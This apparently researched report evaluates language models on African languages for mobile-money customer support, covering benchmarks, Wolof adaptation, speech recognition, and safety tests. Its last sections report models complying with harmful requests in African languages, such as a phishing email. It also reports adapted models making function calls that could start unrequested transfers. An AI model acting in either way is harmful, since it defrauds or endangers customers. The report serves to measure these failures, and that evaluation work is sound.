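Further training in the language can close much of the gap. Across 30 tests of Wolof understanding, Orange's adaptation raised the score of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from 0.10 to 0.36, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.45. But it also halved the model's score on an English test of function calling, from 0.70 to 0.35, mainly because the adapted model triggered actions when none was needed. In a financial chatbot, that fault could matter more than the gain in Wolof.

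The trend looks a little better than it is. These benchmarks are public, so newer models may have been trained on the questions, and Ojo and colleagues point out that nobody outside the companies can check. Researchers also tend to report each model's best result from several wordings of the instructions. GPT-4o scored 60.0% on the African-language knowledge questions with the best of five wordings, but averaged 54.8% across all five. On the other hand, the best models now on sale probably do better than any figure given here, because tests are published well after the models they cover are released. Even the October 2026 Wolof results are for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5, all of which have successors.

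### Arithmetic

Working out what will be left after a withdrawal and its fee takes arithmetic, one of the tasks where accuracy varies most between languages. In IrokoBench, GPT-4o solved 84.0% of the school problems in English, 78.8% in Swahili, 62.0% in Yoruba and 28.0% in Wolof. Newer models do better, but Gemini 2.0 Flash still scored an average of 25 points lower in African languages than in English, and Llama 4 solved 97.6% of the problems in English but 65.0% in African languages. The best Wolof score in tests by Lecorvé and colleagues was about 61%, again from Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached about 26%. Scores also depend heavily on how the test is set up. GPT-4o solved 52.6% of the African-language problems when Adelani and colleagues prompted it to reason step by step, but 17.0% when Adebara and colleagues tested it on a sample of the same problems.

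The models probably misunderstood many of these questions, since they calculate well in English. In a Yoruba example from Ojo and colleagues, Ryan plants two flowers a day for 15 days, and five do not grow. GPT-4o answered 30, ignoring the last condition, and gave the correct answer, 25, only after seeing eight worked examples in Yoruba. A chatbot that made the same mistake with money would leave out a fee, for example. Providers should have ordinary software do the sums, but this helps only if the model passes on every amount and condition the customer mentioned.

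### Translating into English and back

If a model is much better in English, an obvious remedy is to translate the customer's message into English, have the model answer in English, and translate the answer back. This also saves tokens in languages such as Amharic.

Adelani and colleagues tested the first two steps. They translated the African-language questions into English with NLLB-200, an open translation model from Meta, and gave the translations to the language models. The answers were numbers or labels, so they didn't need to be translated back into the African language.

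| Model | Average on African-language questions | Average after translation into English |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 34.0 | 46.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37.1 | 48.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58.3 | 49.1 |
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 49.6 |

After translation, the open models gained more than ten points and the two commercial models lost more than nine, which left all four within about three points of each other. This suggests that the translator limited the scores more than the models did. The arithmetic scores support this. Gemma solved 85.6% of the problems in the original English, but only 46.1% when NLLB-200 had translated them back into English from an African language. The human translation into the African languages may have caused some of that loss, but not all of it, because GPT-4o solved more of the problems from the African-language text than from NLLB-200's English translation.

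Translation therefore helps where the translator handles the language better than the model does. It raised Gemma's arithmetic score in Yoruba from 22.4% to 48.4%, but slightly lowered its score in Swahili, which Gemma already handled well. It made almost no difference to the open models' scores on the Wolof knowledge questions because NLLB-200 translates Wolof poorly.

The last step, translating the reply back into the customer's language, is harder than translating the question into English. Adebara and colleagues measured translation quality with BLEU, which scores overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged about 19 when translating from African languages into English and 9 in the other direction.

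Translation systems have improved since these tests. For Lecorvé and colleagues, two native speakers rated 50 sentences that Google Translate had translated into Wolof, giving them an average of 4.59 out of 5 for keeping the meaning. A provider considering the workaround now would have to repeat the comparison with a current translator and a current model. Little published work is available. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026), which tests four commercial models on 10,000 sentences, notes that nobody had systematically compared several current models in both languages before.

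Averages like these are also a poor measure of the errors that cost customers money. BLEU penalises a wrong amount no more than a wrong adjective, and a sentence with one digit missing can still get a nearly perfect score. Three kinds of error are especially dangerous in a payment service. The Swahili examples below are invented.

- **Names.** "Nimetuma kwa Neema" means "I sent it to Neema". Neema is a common name and also the word for grace, so a translator might write "I sent it to Grace", and the chatbot would then look for the wrong recipient.
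- **Amounts and times.** "Laki mbili" is 200,000, and a system that does not know "laki" could turn it into 2,000. "Saa mbili asubuhi" is literally "hour two in the morning" but means eight o'clock, because Swahili speakers count the hours from sunrise.
- **Negations.** In Yoruba the difference can be a single accent. A sentence in AfroBench contains the words "Màmá ò gbàgbọ́", "Mama did not believe". Without its accent, the negative "ò" looks the same as "ó", which is not negative, and many people type without accents.

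A provider can prevent amounts and receipt numbers from being mistranslated by replacing them with placeholders before translation and restoring them afterwards. Placeholders don't prevent the loss of a "not", which can change "the money has not arrived" to "the money has arrived" during translation in either direction.

### Exam questions and customer messages

A very low score on these tests is a strong warning that a model will do poorly as a support chatbot. A model that cannot answer cleanly written school questions in Wolof will probably struggle with a hurried complaint about a missing payment. A high score is weaker evidence that a model will do well, because customer support differs from these tests in several ways.

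Translated test questions differ from the messages customers write. Adebara and colleagues found that such questions rely heavily on borrowed words and do not always reflect how people use the language. Adelani and colleagues acknowledge that their own translations may have this problem. The TruthfulQA questions are also mostly about American and European matters. Real messages in Nairobi mix Swahili and English with Sheng, the city's slang. *Beyond Metrics* (Ochieng, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested seven older models on WhatsApp chats in that mixture, asking them to judge the sentiment and explain their judgements. Two models from the French company Mistral had high F1 scores, but their explanations showed that they had missed nuances of language and context. A classifier that reaches correct answers through faulty reasoning may fail on new messages.

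The form of the answer affects scores even more. Most of these benchmarks let the model choose from a list, while a customer needs a written reply. Tonja and colleagues had native speakers write questions about pictures of local life, then tested models on them in both formats. In English, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 78% right when it could choose from four options and 38% when it had to write the answer. Several small open models scored close to zero when they had to write answers to questions in African languages. The drop for a support chatbot is probably somewhat smaller, because questions about local culture are harder than questions about fees and an open question often has several acceptable answers. But a multiple-choice score is a poor guide to how often a chatbot's written answers will be right.

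General benchmarks are also a poor guide to how well a chatbot will answer questions about a provider's own rules. Most test what the model remembers from training, whereas a support chatbot should take its answer from a retrieved passage, which could make its task easier. The closest task in AfroBench gives the model a question in an African language and a passage in English or French, as would happen if a bank's help pages were only in English. GPT-4o scored 43.4 out of 100 on this task, and Aya-101, a much weaker model on most tasks, scored 62.5. The measure counts words shared with a short reference answer, so GPT-4o may have lost points for correct answers that were too long. These results are from 2024, and the newer models in the table above were not tested on this task.

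Gains on one kind of task may not carry over to conversation. *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026) took models that Yu and colleagues had trained further on African languages and tested them as tutors for English speakers learning those languages. A model judge rated them below the models they had started from, and below some much smaller ones. Tutoring in English differs greatly from the tasks the extra training was for, but so does helping a customer with a missing transfer.

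## Tests on banking and customer-care requests, in text and speech

School questions are only a rough guide to how well models handle customer service, so some researchers have tested models on the questions people ask banks and phone companies. The most detailed results are for Wolof and come from a public set of translated banking queries and Orange's own customer-care material.

### Sorting Wolof queries by purpose

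The public set is WolBanking77, whose 9,791 queries and 77 intents come from Banking77, an English collection of 13,083 questions to a bank's customer service. Linguists in Dakar translated the queries by hand and adapted the wording to local usage. For example, they changed "ATM" to "GAB", the French abbreviation. In a typical query, "Jotuma xaalis bi ma ñu ma waroon a delloo", a customer complains that a refund hasn't arrived.

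In *WolBanking 77*, Kandji, Precioso and colleagues (2025) trained several kinds of classifier on 80% of the Wolof queries and tested them on the other 20%. They did this with both a sample of 5,000 queries and the full set.

| Classifier | F1, sample of 5,000 | F1, all 9,791 |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts with logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Multilingual sentence encoder with a small neural network | 0.55 | 0.42 |
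| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 0.75 | 0.55 |

AfroXLMR, a multilingual model with further training on 17 African languages but not Wolof, had the best score on the sample, 0.79. BERT, which had learned only from English text before this experiment, came second, ahead of AfroLM, whose training had included Wolof. Training on a few thousand labelled queries apparently mattered more than earlier exposure to the language.

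On the full set, the larger Llama model had a recall of 0.55, so it failed to recognise roughly 45% of the queries. Counting words while ignoring their order worked almost as well and needs very little computing power, so providers should try it before paying for a larger model.

All the classifiers in the table did worse on the full set than on the sample, although more training data normally raises scores. The paper doesn't explain the drop. The sample may cover fewer of the 77 intents, or the remaining translations may be less consistent. One of the paper's examples shows how a translation can make a label wrong. The English query "How long does it take for deliver to the US?" is probably about a bank card. The Wolof version, "Ban diir la wara am ngir yonnee xaalis Etats-Uni?", is about how long it takes to send money there. If the query kept its original label, a classifier that correctly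 identified the intent of the Wolof would be marked wrong.

The scores are also a poor measure of performance on rare requests. Kandji and colleagues weighted their averages by how often each intent occurs, and the most common intent has 200 examples while the rarest has 24. A classifier could therefore miss every query of the rarest kind with almost no effect on its average. The dataset also allows only one intent per query, but a customer may report a stolen phone and ask for their balance in the same message.

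Many of the queries concern credit cards or disposable virtual cards, because the English originals came from a bank's customers. A mobile-money provider in Dakar would receive more messages about wrong numbers, agents and cash withdrawals. It would need its own list of intents and examples, and its classifier might do better or worse than those tested here.

To act on a request, a chatbot needs its details as well as its intent. In "Send 5,000 francs to Awa", the intent is a transfer, and the details are the amount and the recipient. Engineers call these details slots and call the task of finding them slot filling. WolBanking77 has no slot labels, so it does not test whether a chatbot can tell 5,000 francs from 50,000. Injongo, a dataset from 2025, covers both intent detection and slot filling in 16 African languages, including Wolof. Its domains include banking, travel, utilities, the home,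 and kitchen and dining. Kandji and colleagues knew of no other text dataset for African languages with a banking section.

### The same banking queries in three languages

Orange tested its Wolof-adapted models and several commercial ones on a much wider range of work. Lecorvé and colleagues report results on 63 tasks, of which 35 involve Wolof and 13 use Orange's internal documents and customer conversations. They put every result on a common scale:

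score = (result − result of guessing) / (best possible result − result of guessing)

On questions with four options, guessing gets 25% right, so a model that gets 70% right scores (70 − 25) / (100 − 25) = 0.60. A negative score means the model did worse than guessing.

The average scores for understanding each language were as follows.

| Model | English (22 tasks) | French (16 tasks) | Wolof (30 tasks) |
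|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-14B adapted to Wolof | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.36 |

The columns contain different tasks, so scores can fairly be compared between models in the same column but not between languages in the same row. The English tasks include mathematics problems and science questions, while the Wolof ones include labelling parts of speech and finding evidence in a text. Some tasks also count towards more than one language. For example, translating from French into Wolof counts as French understanding, so a model that writes poor Wolof loses points in the French column. This may partly explain why every model appears to understand French worse than English.

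The banking queries allow a much better comparison. Orange took 500 queries in each language from WolBanking77 and asked the models to choose among the same intents. The scores below are macro F1, which gives rare intents as much weight as common ones.

| Model | English | French | Wolof | Wolof as a share of English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.45 | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 77% |
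| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 42% |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 16% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.06 | 10% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.03 or less | 6% or less |
| Qwen3-14B adapted to Wolof | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 63% |

French and English scores are almost the same here, which supports the view that the French gap in the averages comes from the choice of tasks. Wolof scores are much lower for every model, and the choice of tasks does not explain that drop.

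Performance can vary greatly between languages. GPT-5 nano, a small, cheap version of GPT-5, came second in English but was nearly useless in Wolof. A bank in Senegal that compared models in French would have no reason to reject it, and would discover the problem only after Wolof-speaking customers had used the chatbot.

The task is hard in any language because many of the 77 intents are similar, such as a pending transfer and a transfer that has not reached the recipient. Even GPT-5 scored only 0.67 in English. A Wolof score of 0.45 therefore reflects some confusion between similar intents as well as trouble with the language. The English queries have been public since 2020, so the commercial models' training data may include them, which would make the language gap look bigger than it is.

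Even so, the gap on the banking queries is far wider than general benchmarks suggest. GPT-5 scored 22 points lower in Wolof than in English, while in AfroBench the older GPT-4.1 was only 3.4 points worse at sorting requests by intent in African languages than in English. AfroBench's figure is an average over 14 languages, many of which have far more text available than Wolof, and its intents may be easier to tell apart. A provider can't use such an average to predict how well a model will sort customers' messages in one particular language.

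Large models don't clearly beat small trained classifiers at this job either. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.48, below the 0.55 that Kandji and colleagues got from a three-billion-parameter model and the 0.53 they got from counting words. The test queries and averaging methods differ, so the order could change in a direct comparison. But a provider with several thousand labelled Wolof messages could probably sort new ones about as accurately with a small classifier on its own machines as with a large paid commercial model.

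### Company questions and customer conversations

In the Orange free-text test most like a working chatbot, the model receives a customer's question and a company document, both in Wolof, and must reply in Wolof. On the 122 questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.23, the adapted 8- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen models 0.22 and 0.21, GPT-5 0.20 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 0.18. Qwen3-14B scored 0.11 without adaptation.

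These low scores come from METEOR, which measures how closely a text overlaps with a reference version, so they don't mean that four out of five answers were wrong. METEOR suits Wolof badly because speakers spell words differently and borrow freely from French. Lecorvé and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.12 between METEOR and native speakers' ratings of 50 translations. The commercial models scored 0.65 to 0.70 on the French version of the test, but a model judge graded those answers, so the French and Wolof scores are not comparable. Differences of a few hundredths between the leading models mean little. The gap between the adapted and unadapted Qwen models is more believable because a blind comparison by Wolof speakers also showed it.

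Orange also tested how well models can analyse completed customer conversations, using 150 in Wolof. On the scale below, guessing would again score 0.

| Model | Outcome of the case | Customer's sentiment | Finding personal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-14B adapted to Wolof | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
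| Qwen3-14B | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.15 |

All the models did poorly at this, and they were hardly better than chance at recognising sentiment. If a chatbot handed a conversation to a human agent only when it detected anger, many angry Wolof speakers would probably never reach one. A manager who used the same models to count resolved cases would get unreliable figures. The weak scores for personal data matter for privacy, because a company might want to remove names and account numbers before sending a conversation to an outside provider.

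It is unclear how much of this is due to Wolof, because Orange had no matching conversations in English or French. Sentiment is partly a matter of opinion, so human annotators might also disagree. The test for personal data gives credit only for exact matches, so a model that found a name but included one extra word would get no credit.

### What adaptation to Wolof gained

Commercial models are costly, and the law in Senegal can restrict the use of powerful cloud services, so Orange wanted models it could run itself. It adapted five sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

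The training set contained about 446,000 examples. Nearly half were general instructions and dialogues in machine-translated Wolof, about 40% were pairs of French and Wolof sentences, and about 10% were English examples of function calling, which Orange included to preserve that skill. The researchers then trained most sizes of the model further on pairs of better and worse answers. For the two largest, they also averaged the parameters of the original and retrained versions. This averaging, called merging, moves a model partway back towards its original behaviour. Each training run took between a few hours and a few days on only one or two data-centre graphics processors.

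The table shows the scores before and after adaptation.

| Skill | 14 billion parameters | 8 billion | 4 billion | 0.6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding Wolof | 0.10 → 0.36 | 0.07 → 0.33 | 0.07 → 0.30 | 0.06 → 0.12 |
| Writing Wolof | 0.00 → 0.31 | −0.03 → 0.28 | −0.02 → 0.27 | 0.03 → 0.17 |
| Understanding English | 0.52 → 0.56 | 0.49 → 0.54 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.33 → 0.26 |
| Following instructions | 0.67 → 0.58 | 0.63 → 0.57 | 0.59 → 0.49 | 0.38 → 0.13 |
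| Function calling | 0.70 → 0.35 | 0.67 → 0.46 | 0.68 → 0.37 | 0.53 → 0.23 |

Adaptation produced large gains in Wolof. The adapted 4- and 8-billion-parameter models beat their originals on all 24 public Wolof tasks, and the 14-billion-parameter model did so on 23. An adapted 4-billion-parameter model scored about the same on Wolof understanding as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 0.31. The larger models also retained their English ability. The smallest model improved somewhat in Wolof but lost much of its other ability, so it would be a poor choice for a chatbot even where computing power is scarce.

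Adaptation also raised the 14-billion-parameter model's average on four English tests of safety and ethics from 0.54 to 0.73. Lecorvé and colleagues did not run these tests in Wolof, and they call for local tests covering phishing, among other things.

### What it cost

The drop in function-calling performance, mostly caused by unnecessary calls, is the most worrying result for a financial service. Orange measured this drop on 3,641 English instructions.

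In one WolBanking77 query, "Dama wara yónnee xaalis, ndax mën naa jëfandikoo sama kàrtu kredi?", a customer who has to send money asks whether they can use their credit card. The customer only wants an explanation, but a model that calls functions too readily might start a transfer, and might also invent the amount and recipient, which the message doesn't give. A needless balance check does little harm, but a needless transfer can cost the customer money, and a needless block can leave them without access to their account.

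The provider can limit the damage from the chatbot's errors with safeguards outside the model. It can restrict the chatbot to functions that only look up information, or have ordinary software display the amount and recipient and ask for a PIN before any money moves. The second safeguard is weaker for customers who can't read the confirmation screen.

A provider can't tell from the score how often its own chatbot would do this, because the score is an average over many kinds of instruction, all in English and few resembling a payment. The error rate for Wolof messages could be higher or lower. Orange did not design these models to carry out actions and is now working on the problem.

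This seems to be a common side effect of adapting Qwen models to Wolof. Oolel, a Wolof model from another developer, builds on the previous generation, Qwen2.5. It scored 0.00 on the same test, while the standard Qwen2.5 model of the same size scored 0.62.

Two of Orange's experiments suggest that much of the loss is avoidable. In one, merging the 8-billion-parameter model straight after its Wolof training, without the step that uses better and worse answers, gave a function-calling score of 0.50, compared with 0.46 for the released version. Its Wolof understanding score was slightly lower, at 0.31 instead of 0.33. In an earlier trial with Qwen2.5, adding 380 tokens to the vocabulary before training kept the function-calling score at 0.59, close to the original 0.62. Without the new tokens, the same training lowered it to 0.12. The model with the larger vocabulary also understood Wolof slightly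 better. Orange left this apparently easy fix out of the released models. The evidence for it is weak, because small changes to the training data in other trials moved the function-calling score anywhere from below zero to 0.39.

### What Wolof speakers preferred

Wolof spelling varies so much that automatic scores are doubtful, so Orange also had twelve Wolof-speaking employees compare pairs of answers without knowing which model had written each one. They judged 100 examples from each of nine tasks, including company questions, summaries of customer conversations, banking intents and translations of banking queries. They could prefer one answer, call both good or both bad, or skip the pair.

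The researchers turned the choices into Elo ratings, the system that chess federations use to rank players. The difference between two ratings gives the expected share of comparisons that the higher-rated model would win:

expected share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference/400))

| Model | Overall | Correctness | Quality of the Wolof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1112 | 1104 | 1066 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1093 | 1082 | 1062 |
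| Qwen3-8B adapted to Wolof | 1051 | 1035 | 1058 |
| Oolel | 1002 | 994 | 1038 |
| Qwen3-8B | 742 | 785 | 777 |

Overall, Gemini 2.5 Flash leads the adapted model by 61 points, so by this formula it would win about 59% of their comparisons. The adapted model's result is good for an 8-billion-parameter model that a company can run on its own hardware. The original Qwen3-8B scored far below every other model, which confirms that adaptation improved it substantially.

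The adapted model came closer to Gemini 2.5 Flash in the quality of its Wolof than in correctness. The difference was 8 points for language, which amounts to a 51–49 split, and 69 points for correctness, or about 60–40. Customers would therefore find the two models' answers about equally well written, although the adapted model is wrong more often. This is risky in a payment service because good Wolof may lead customers to trust a wrong answer.

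Elo ratings compare models with each other, so they don't show how many answers were good enough to send to a customer. A model that makes frequent mistakes can still have a high rating if the others are worse. Orange left GPT-5, Claude and its own 14-billion-parameter model out of the comparison. The annotators worked for the company that built one of the models, but they didn't know which answers came from that model.

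### Near-perfect speech recognition on rehearsed sentences

Many Wolof speakers would rather talk to a chatbot than type. The audio part of WolBanking77 seems to promise that this will work. Kandji and colleagues trained three speech recognition models on it and measured their word error rates:

| Model | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Canary-1b-flash (Nvidia) | 0.59% |
| Phi-4-multimodal (Microsoft) | 3.1% |
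| Distil-Whisper large v3.5 | 4.63% |

An error rate of 0.59%, or about one wrong word in 170, is not a plausible measure of how well these models recognize Wolof speech in general. Phi-4, one of the leading systems, averages 6.14% on a set of well-known speech benchmarks in languages with far more data, whereas these models had less than an hour of training in Wolof.

The most likely explanation is that the models were trained on other recordings of the test sentences. The dataset contains 3,204 recordings of only 263 different sentences, an average of about 12 each. Kandji and colleagues put 80% of the recordings in the training set and 20% in the test set, with the same proportions of intents in both. They don't mention keeping all the recordings of a sentence in the same set. Orange later tested on 641 recordings from this dataset, which is a fifth of 3,204, rounded up. One would expect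 that number if the researchers had split the data by recording rather than by sentence.

If the recordings were split at random, some sentences almost certainly appeared in both the training and test sets. For a test sentence with 11 other recordings, the chance that all 11 also landed in the test set, leaving none for training, is 0.2¹¹, or about one in 49 million. A model could then do very well by learning to recognise 263 fixed sentences, and its training data would also have included many of the test speakers.

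The recordings differ from real calls in other ways too:

- **Speakers.** They were students aged 22 to 36, with an average age of 26. Literacy in Senegal is lowest among people over 70, at between 13% and 20%, so the people who most need a voice service are missing from the data. Kandji and colleagues plan to add older speakers. They also warn that accents in Gambia and Mauritania differ enough to cause problems.
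- **Manner of speaking.** The students had a phonetic transcription of each prepared sentence to help them and could start again after a mistake. Callers hesitate, correct themselves and change their minds halfway through a sentence.
- **Sound.** The sessions took place in a controlled environment, and the recordings have a higher sound quality than an ordinary phone call. A customer may be calling from a market or a bus.
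- **Vocabulary.** Even with only 272 different words to learn, the models misspelled rare ones, and in a payment service these would include most people's names.
- **Numbers.** One of the ten intents is stating the amount of a transfer, but the researchers deleted numbers from the text before training. The error rate therefore can't show whether a model hears amounts correctly, unless the amounts were in words.

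The share of messages with an error can be much higher than the word error rate. The written queries in WolBanking77 average about 12 words. If each word has a 0.59% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error in 12 words is 1 − 0.9941^12, or about 7%. At Distil-Whisper's word error rate of 4.63%, the chance is about 43%.

### From transcript to intent

A transcription error matters to the customer if it makes the chatbot misunderstand the request. Lecorvé and colleagues tested whether this happens with the 641 recordings. They gave language models a transcript made either by a person or by speech recognition software, and asked them to identify the customer's intent.

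| Model | Human transcript | Machine transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-14B adapted to Wolof | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.26 | 0.22 |

The models that handle Wolof best lost almost no points, probably because they could still infer a sentence's purpose from the correctly transcribed words. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did worse on the human transcripts, lost 11 points. Speech recognition errors may therefore do the most damage in languages that the language model already handles poorly.

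These scores are much higher than the ones for written banking queries, mainly because the models chose among 10 intents instead of 77. Many requests are also repeated, since the 641 recordings contain at most 263 different sentences. Real calls would produce worse transcripts. Orange says its evaluation should cover transcription errors and users with low literacy more fully.

Recognising the intent is also easier than getting the details right. A chatbot can miss several words of "I want to send 5,000 francs to my sister Awa" and still recognise a transfer, but it needs the amount and the name to carry it out. None of these speech results measures how often chatbots miss such details.

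Amounts of money are especially easy to misinterpret in Wolof. Speakers often count money in *dërëm*, a unit of five francs, so "juróomi junni", literally "five thousand", means 25,000 francs. The same person may switch to French in the next sentence and say "cinq mille", which means 5,000 francs. Even if speech recognition got every word right, a model that translated the Wolof literally would send 5,000 francs instead of 25,000.

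Researchers and local vendors in South Africa also warn that imported AI voice agents misinterpret accents and the country's languages, according to *Lost in translation* (Mazodze, 2026). The vendors sell competing products and so benefit from this claim, but nothing in the WolBanking77 recordings contradicts it. A model trained on 263 sentences spoken by students in Dakar has not been tested on a caller who has a different accent and a bad phone line and must spell an unfamiliar name.

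## Tests of whether models refuse harmful requests and answer safe ones

Orange tested the safety of its Wolof models only in English, so its tests don't show whether the models would refuse a fraudster who writes in Wolof. Other researchers have tested refusals in African languages by giving a model some requests it should refuse and some it should answer, then sorting the replies.

### Scores in ten languages

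*AfriGuard*, from October 2026, is the largest of these tests. It covers Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu, with about 2,000 requests in each language, half of them safe and half harmful.

The researchers had xAI's Grok 3 invent about 500 situations per language, each set in a country where people speak it. For each situation, Grok wrote two safe and two harmful requests in English. Google Translate translated these into the African language, and native speakers corrected the results. Three native annotators labelled every request as safe or unsafe. One Swahili example concerns criminals who pose as a refugee agency in Goma, in the Democratic Republic of Congo. A harmful request asks for a phishing email in the agency's name, while a safe one asks about the legal requirements for registering a charity there.

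A model judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, then graded 2,500 answers from each of ten models on safety and language quality, both on a scale from 0 to 100. Safety meant helping with safe requests and declining harmful ones.

| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
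| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| AfriqueQwen3.5 9B | 55.1 | 77.4 | 46.3 | 73.8 |
| AfriqueQwen3.5 4B | 50.6 | 70.0 | 39.7 | 68.0 |
| Tiny Aya Global | 49.0 | 79.6 | 35.2 | 74.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 47.1 | 66.9 | 6.4 | 53.7 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 46.3 | 82.2 | 24.2 | 67.4 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 36.0 | 78.0 | 16.4 | 65.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

The safety score is 2 points lower in African languages than in English for GPT-5.6 Luna and 44 points lower for Llama 3.1 8B. The top two models are closed commercial models, so a bank that wanted to run a model on its own machines would have to choose from the other eight. Even for the best of those, the score is 19 points lower in African languages.

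Further training on African languages seems to help. AfriqueQwen3.5 4B, which has had such training, scores about 15 points higher on safety in African languages than the ordinary Qwen3.5 4B, but 8 points lower in English.

Even the best models lose more in language quality than in safety. Gemini 3.6 Flash drops 5 points on safety and 24 on language quality, so customers would often get an appropriate answer in poor Hausa or Igbo.

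Many of the weaker models' replies did no harm only because they were incoherent, incomplete or in the wrong language. *AfriGuard* calls this "incidental non-assistance", which is the same thing as deflection in reply to a harmful request. The judge gave no credit for it, so Llama's score of 32.2 doesn't mean that it helped with two thirds of the harmful requests.

The top scores may overstate how well the models perform. The judge and GPT-5.6 Luna come from the same company, and a judge may rate its own company's models more favourably, although human reviewers agreed with at least 87% of its labels in the three languages they checked. The requests are also clear-cut, because Grok was told to produce harmful requests that were "highly dangerous or illegal" and safe ones that were benign. All three annotators agreed on 98.8% of the safe and unsafe labels. As in Aziz and colleagues' test,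 a model could often tell safe requests from harmful ones by topic alone.

The averages also hide differences between languages. The Wolof part may be the weakest, since annotators rated about 85% of its situations plausible, compared with about 99% or more in the other languages.

### Deflections in place of refusals

In *TukaBench*, Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026) put 543 harmful requests to each model and sorted the answers into refusals, harmful compliance and deflections instead of grading them. Of the requests, 100 are translations from a standard English test, and another 100 are the same requests adapted to African settings. Writers in Nigeria wrote the other 343 in English, and native speakers of each language translated and localised them.

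On average, 16 models refused 78.1% of harmful requests in English and 62.7% in six African languages. Deflections rose from 6.1% to 20.1%, while harmful compliance rose only from 15.8% to 17.2%. The requests were worded plainly, with nothing added to get around the models' safeguards. The table shows the percentages for some of the models, with English first and the African-language average second.

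| Model | Refusal | Deflection | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 56.3 → 17.8 | 3.8 → 44.1 | 39.9 → 38.1 |
| GPT-4o | 79.0 → 60.7 | 4.5 → 15.8 | 16.5 → 23.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.7 → 83.1 | 3.5 → 7.6 | 5.8 → 9.3 |
| Grok 3 | 59.4 → 45.8 | 7.8 → 22.7 | 32.8 → 31.5 |
| Grok 4.3 | 78.7 → 78.1 | 3.4 → 10.3 | 17.9 → 11.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.0 → 53.6 | 21.9 → 44.0 | 2.1 → 2.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.0 → 43.4 | 5.0 → 24.0 | 13.9 → 32.6 |
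| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.7 → 79.9 | 8.4 → 12.6 | 10.9 → 7.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 64.8 → 75.5 | 9.1 → 8.9 | 26.1 → 15.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 81.9 → 68.8 | 2.7 → 14.6 | 15.4 → 16.6 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 83.0 → 61.1 | 5.6 → 20.4 | 11.4 → 18.5 |

OpenAI's models improved between generations, from refusing 17.8% of the harmful requests in African languages with GPT-3.5 to 83.1% with GPT-5.2. Grok also improved, but Gemma 4 refused less often than Gemma 3 in African languages, even though it refused more often in English.

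The cheaper model in a family can be much worse at refusing harmful requests in African languages. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 refused almost equally often in English, but in African languages Haiku's refusals fell by almost half and it complied with harmful requests more than twice as often. On the 100 translated requests, Haiku complied with 2% in English, 11% in Swahili and 58% in Yoruba. Opus complied with 2%, 1% and 7%. Testing only in English would miss this difference, as it would for GPT-5 nano on the Wolof banking queries.

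Deflection does not always mean the model misunderstood the request. Gemini 3.1 Pro deflected 21.9% of the harmful requests in English, a language it understands. Some of those replies were probably harmless answers to a milder version of the question, which would be a reasonable way to handle a harmful request.

If a model deflects a harmful request because it misunderstands it, a better model may comply. On the locally written Amharic requests, deflections fell from about 50% with Grok 3 to 27% with Grok 4.3, while harmful compliance rose from 13.1% to 18.4%. The newer model was still safer overall because refusals rose more than compliance.

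The finding that harmful compliance barely rises depends on labels from a model judge, GPT-4.1, and native speakers found harmful compliance much more often. Three speakers of each language labelled answers from five of the models to 50 harmful requests. By majority vote, 34.9% of the answers were refusals, 32.7% were harmful compliance and 32.3% were deflections. Across all the requests, GPT-4.1 labelled an average of 66% of the same five models' answers as refusals and 18% as harmful compliance. The 50 requests may be harder than the rest, but GPT-4.1 also disagreed with the native speakers on about a third of the individual answers. If the native speakers' labels are more accurate, harmful compliance in African languages could be well above the English level, although the human check did not include English.

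The labeled answers also differed widely by language. Refusals made up 61.6% of answers in Swahili but only 15.2% in Amharic, where most of the rest were deflections. Hausa had few deflections and the highest rate of harmful compliance, at 47.6%. The models apparently processed Hausa well enough to carry out the requests.

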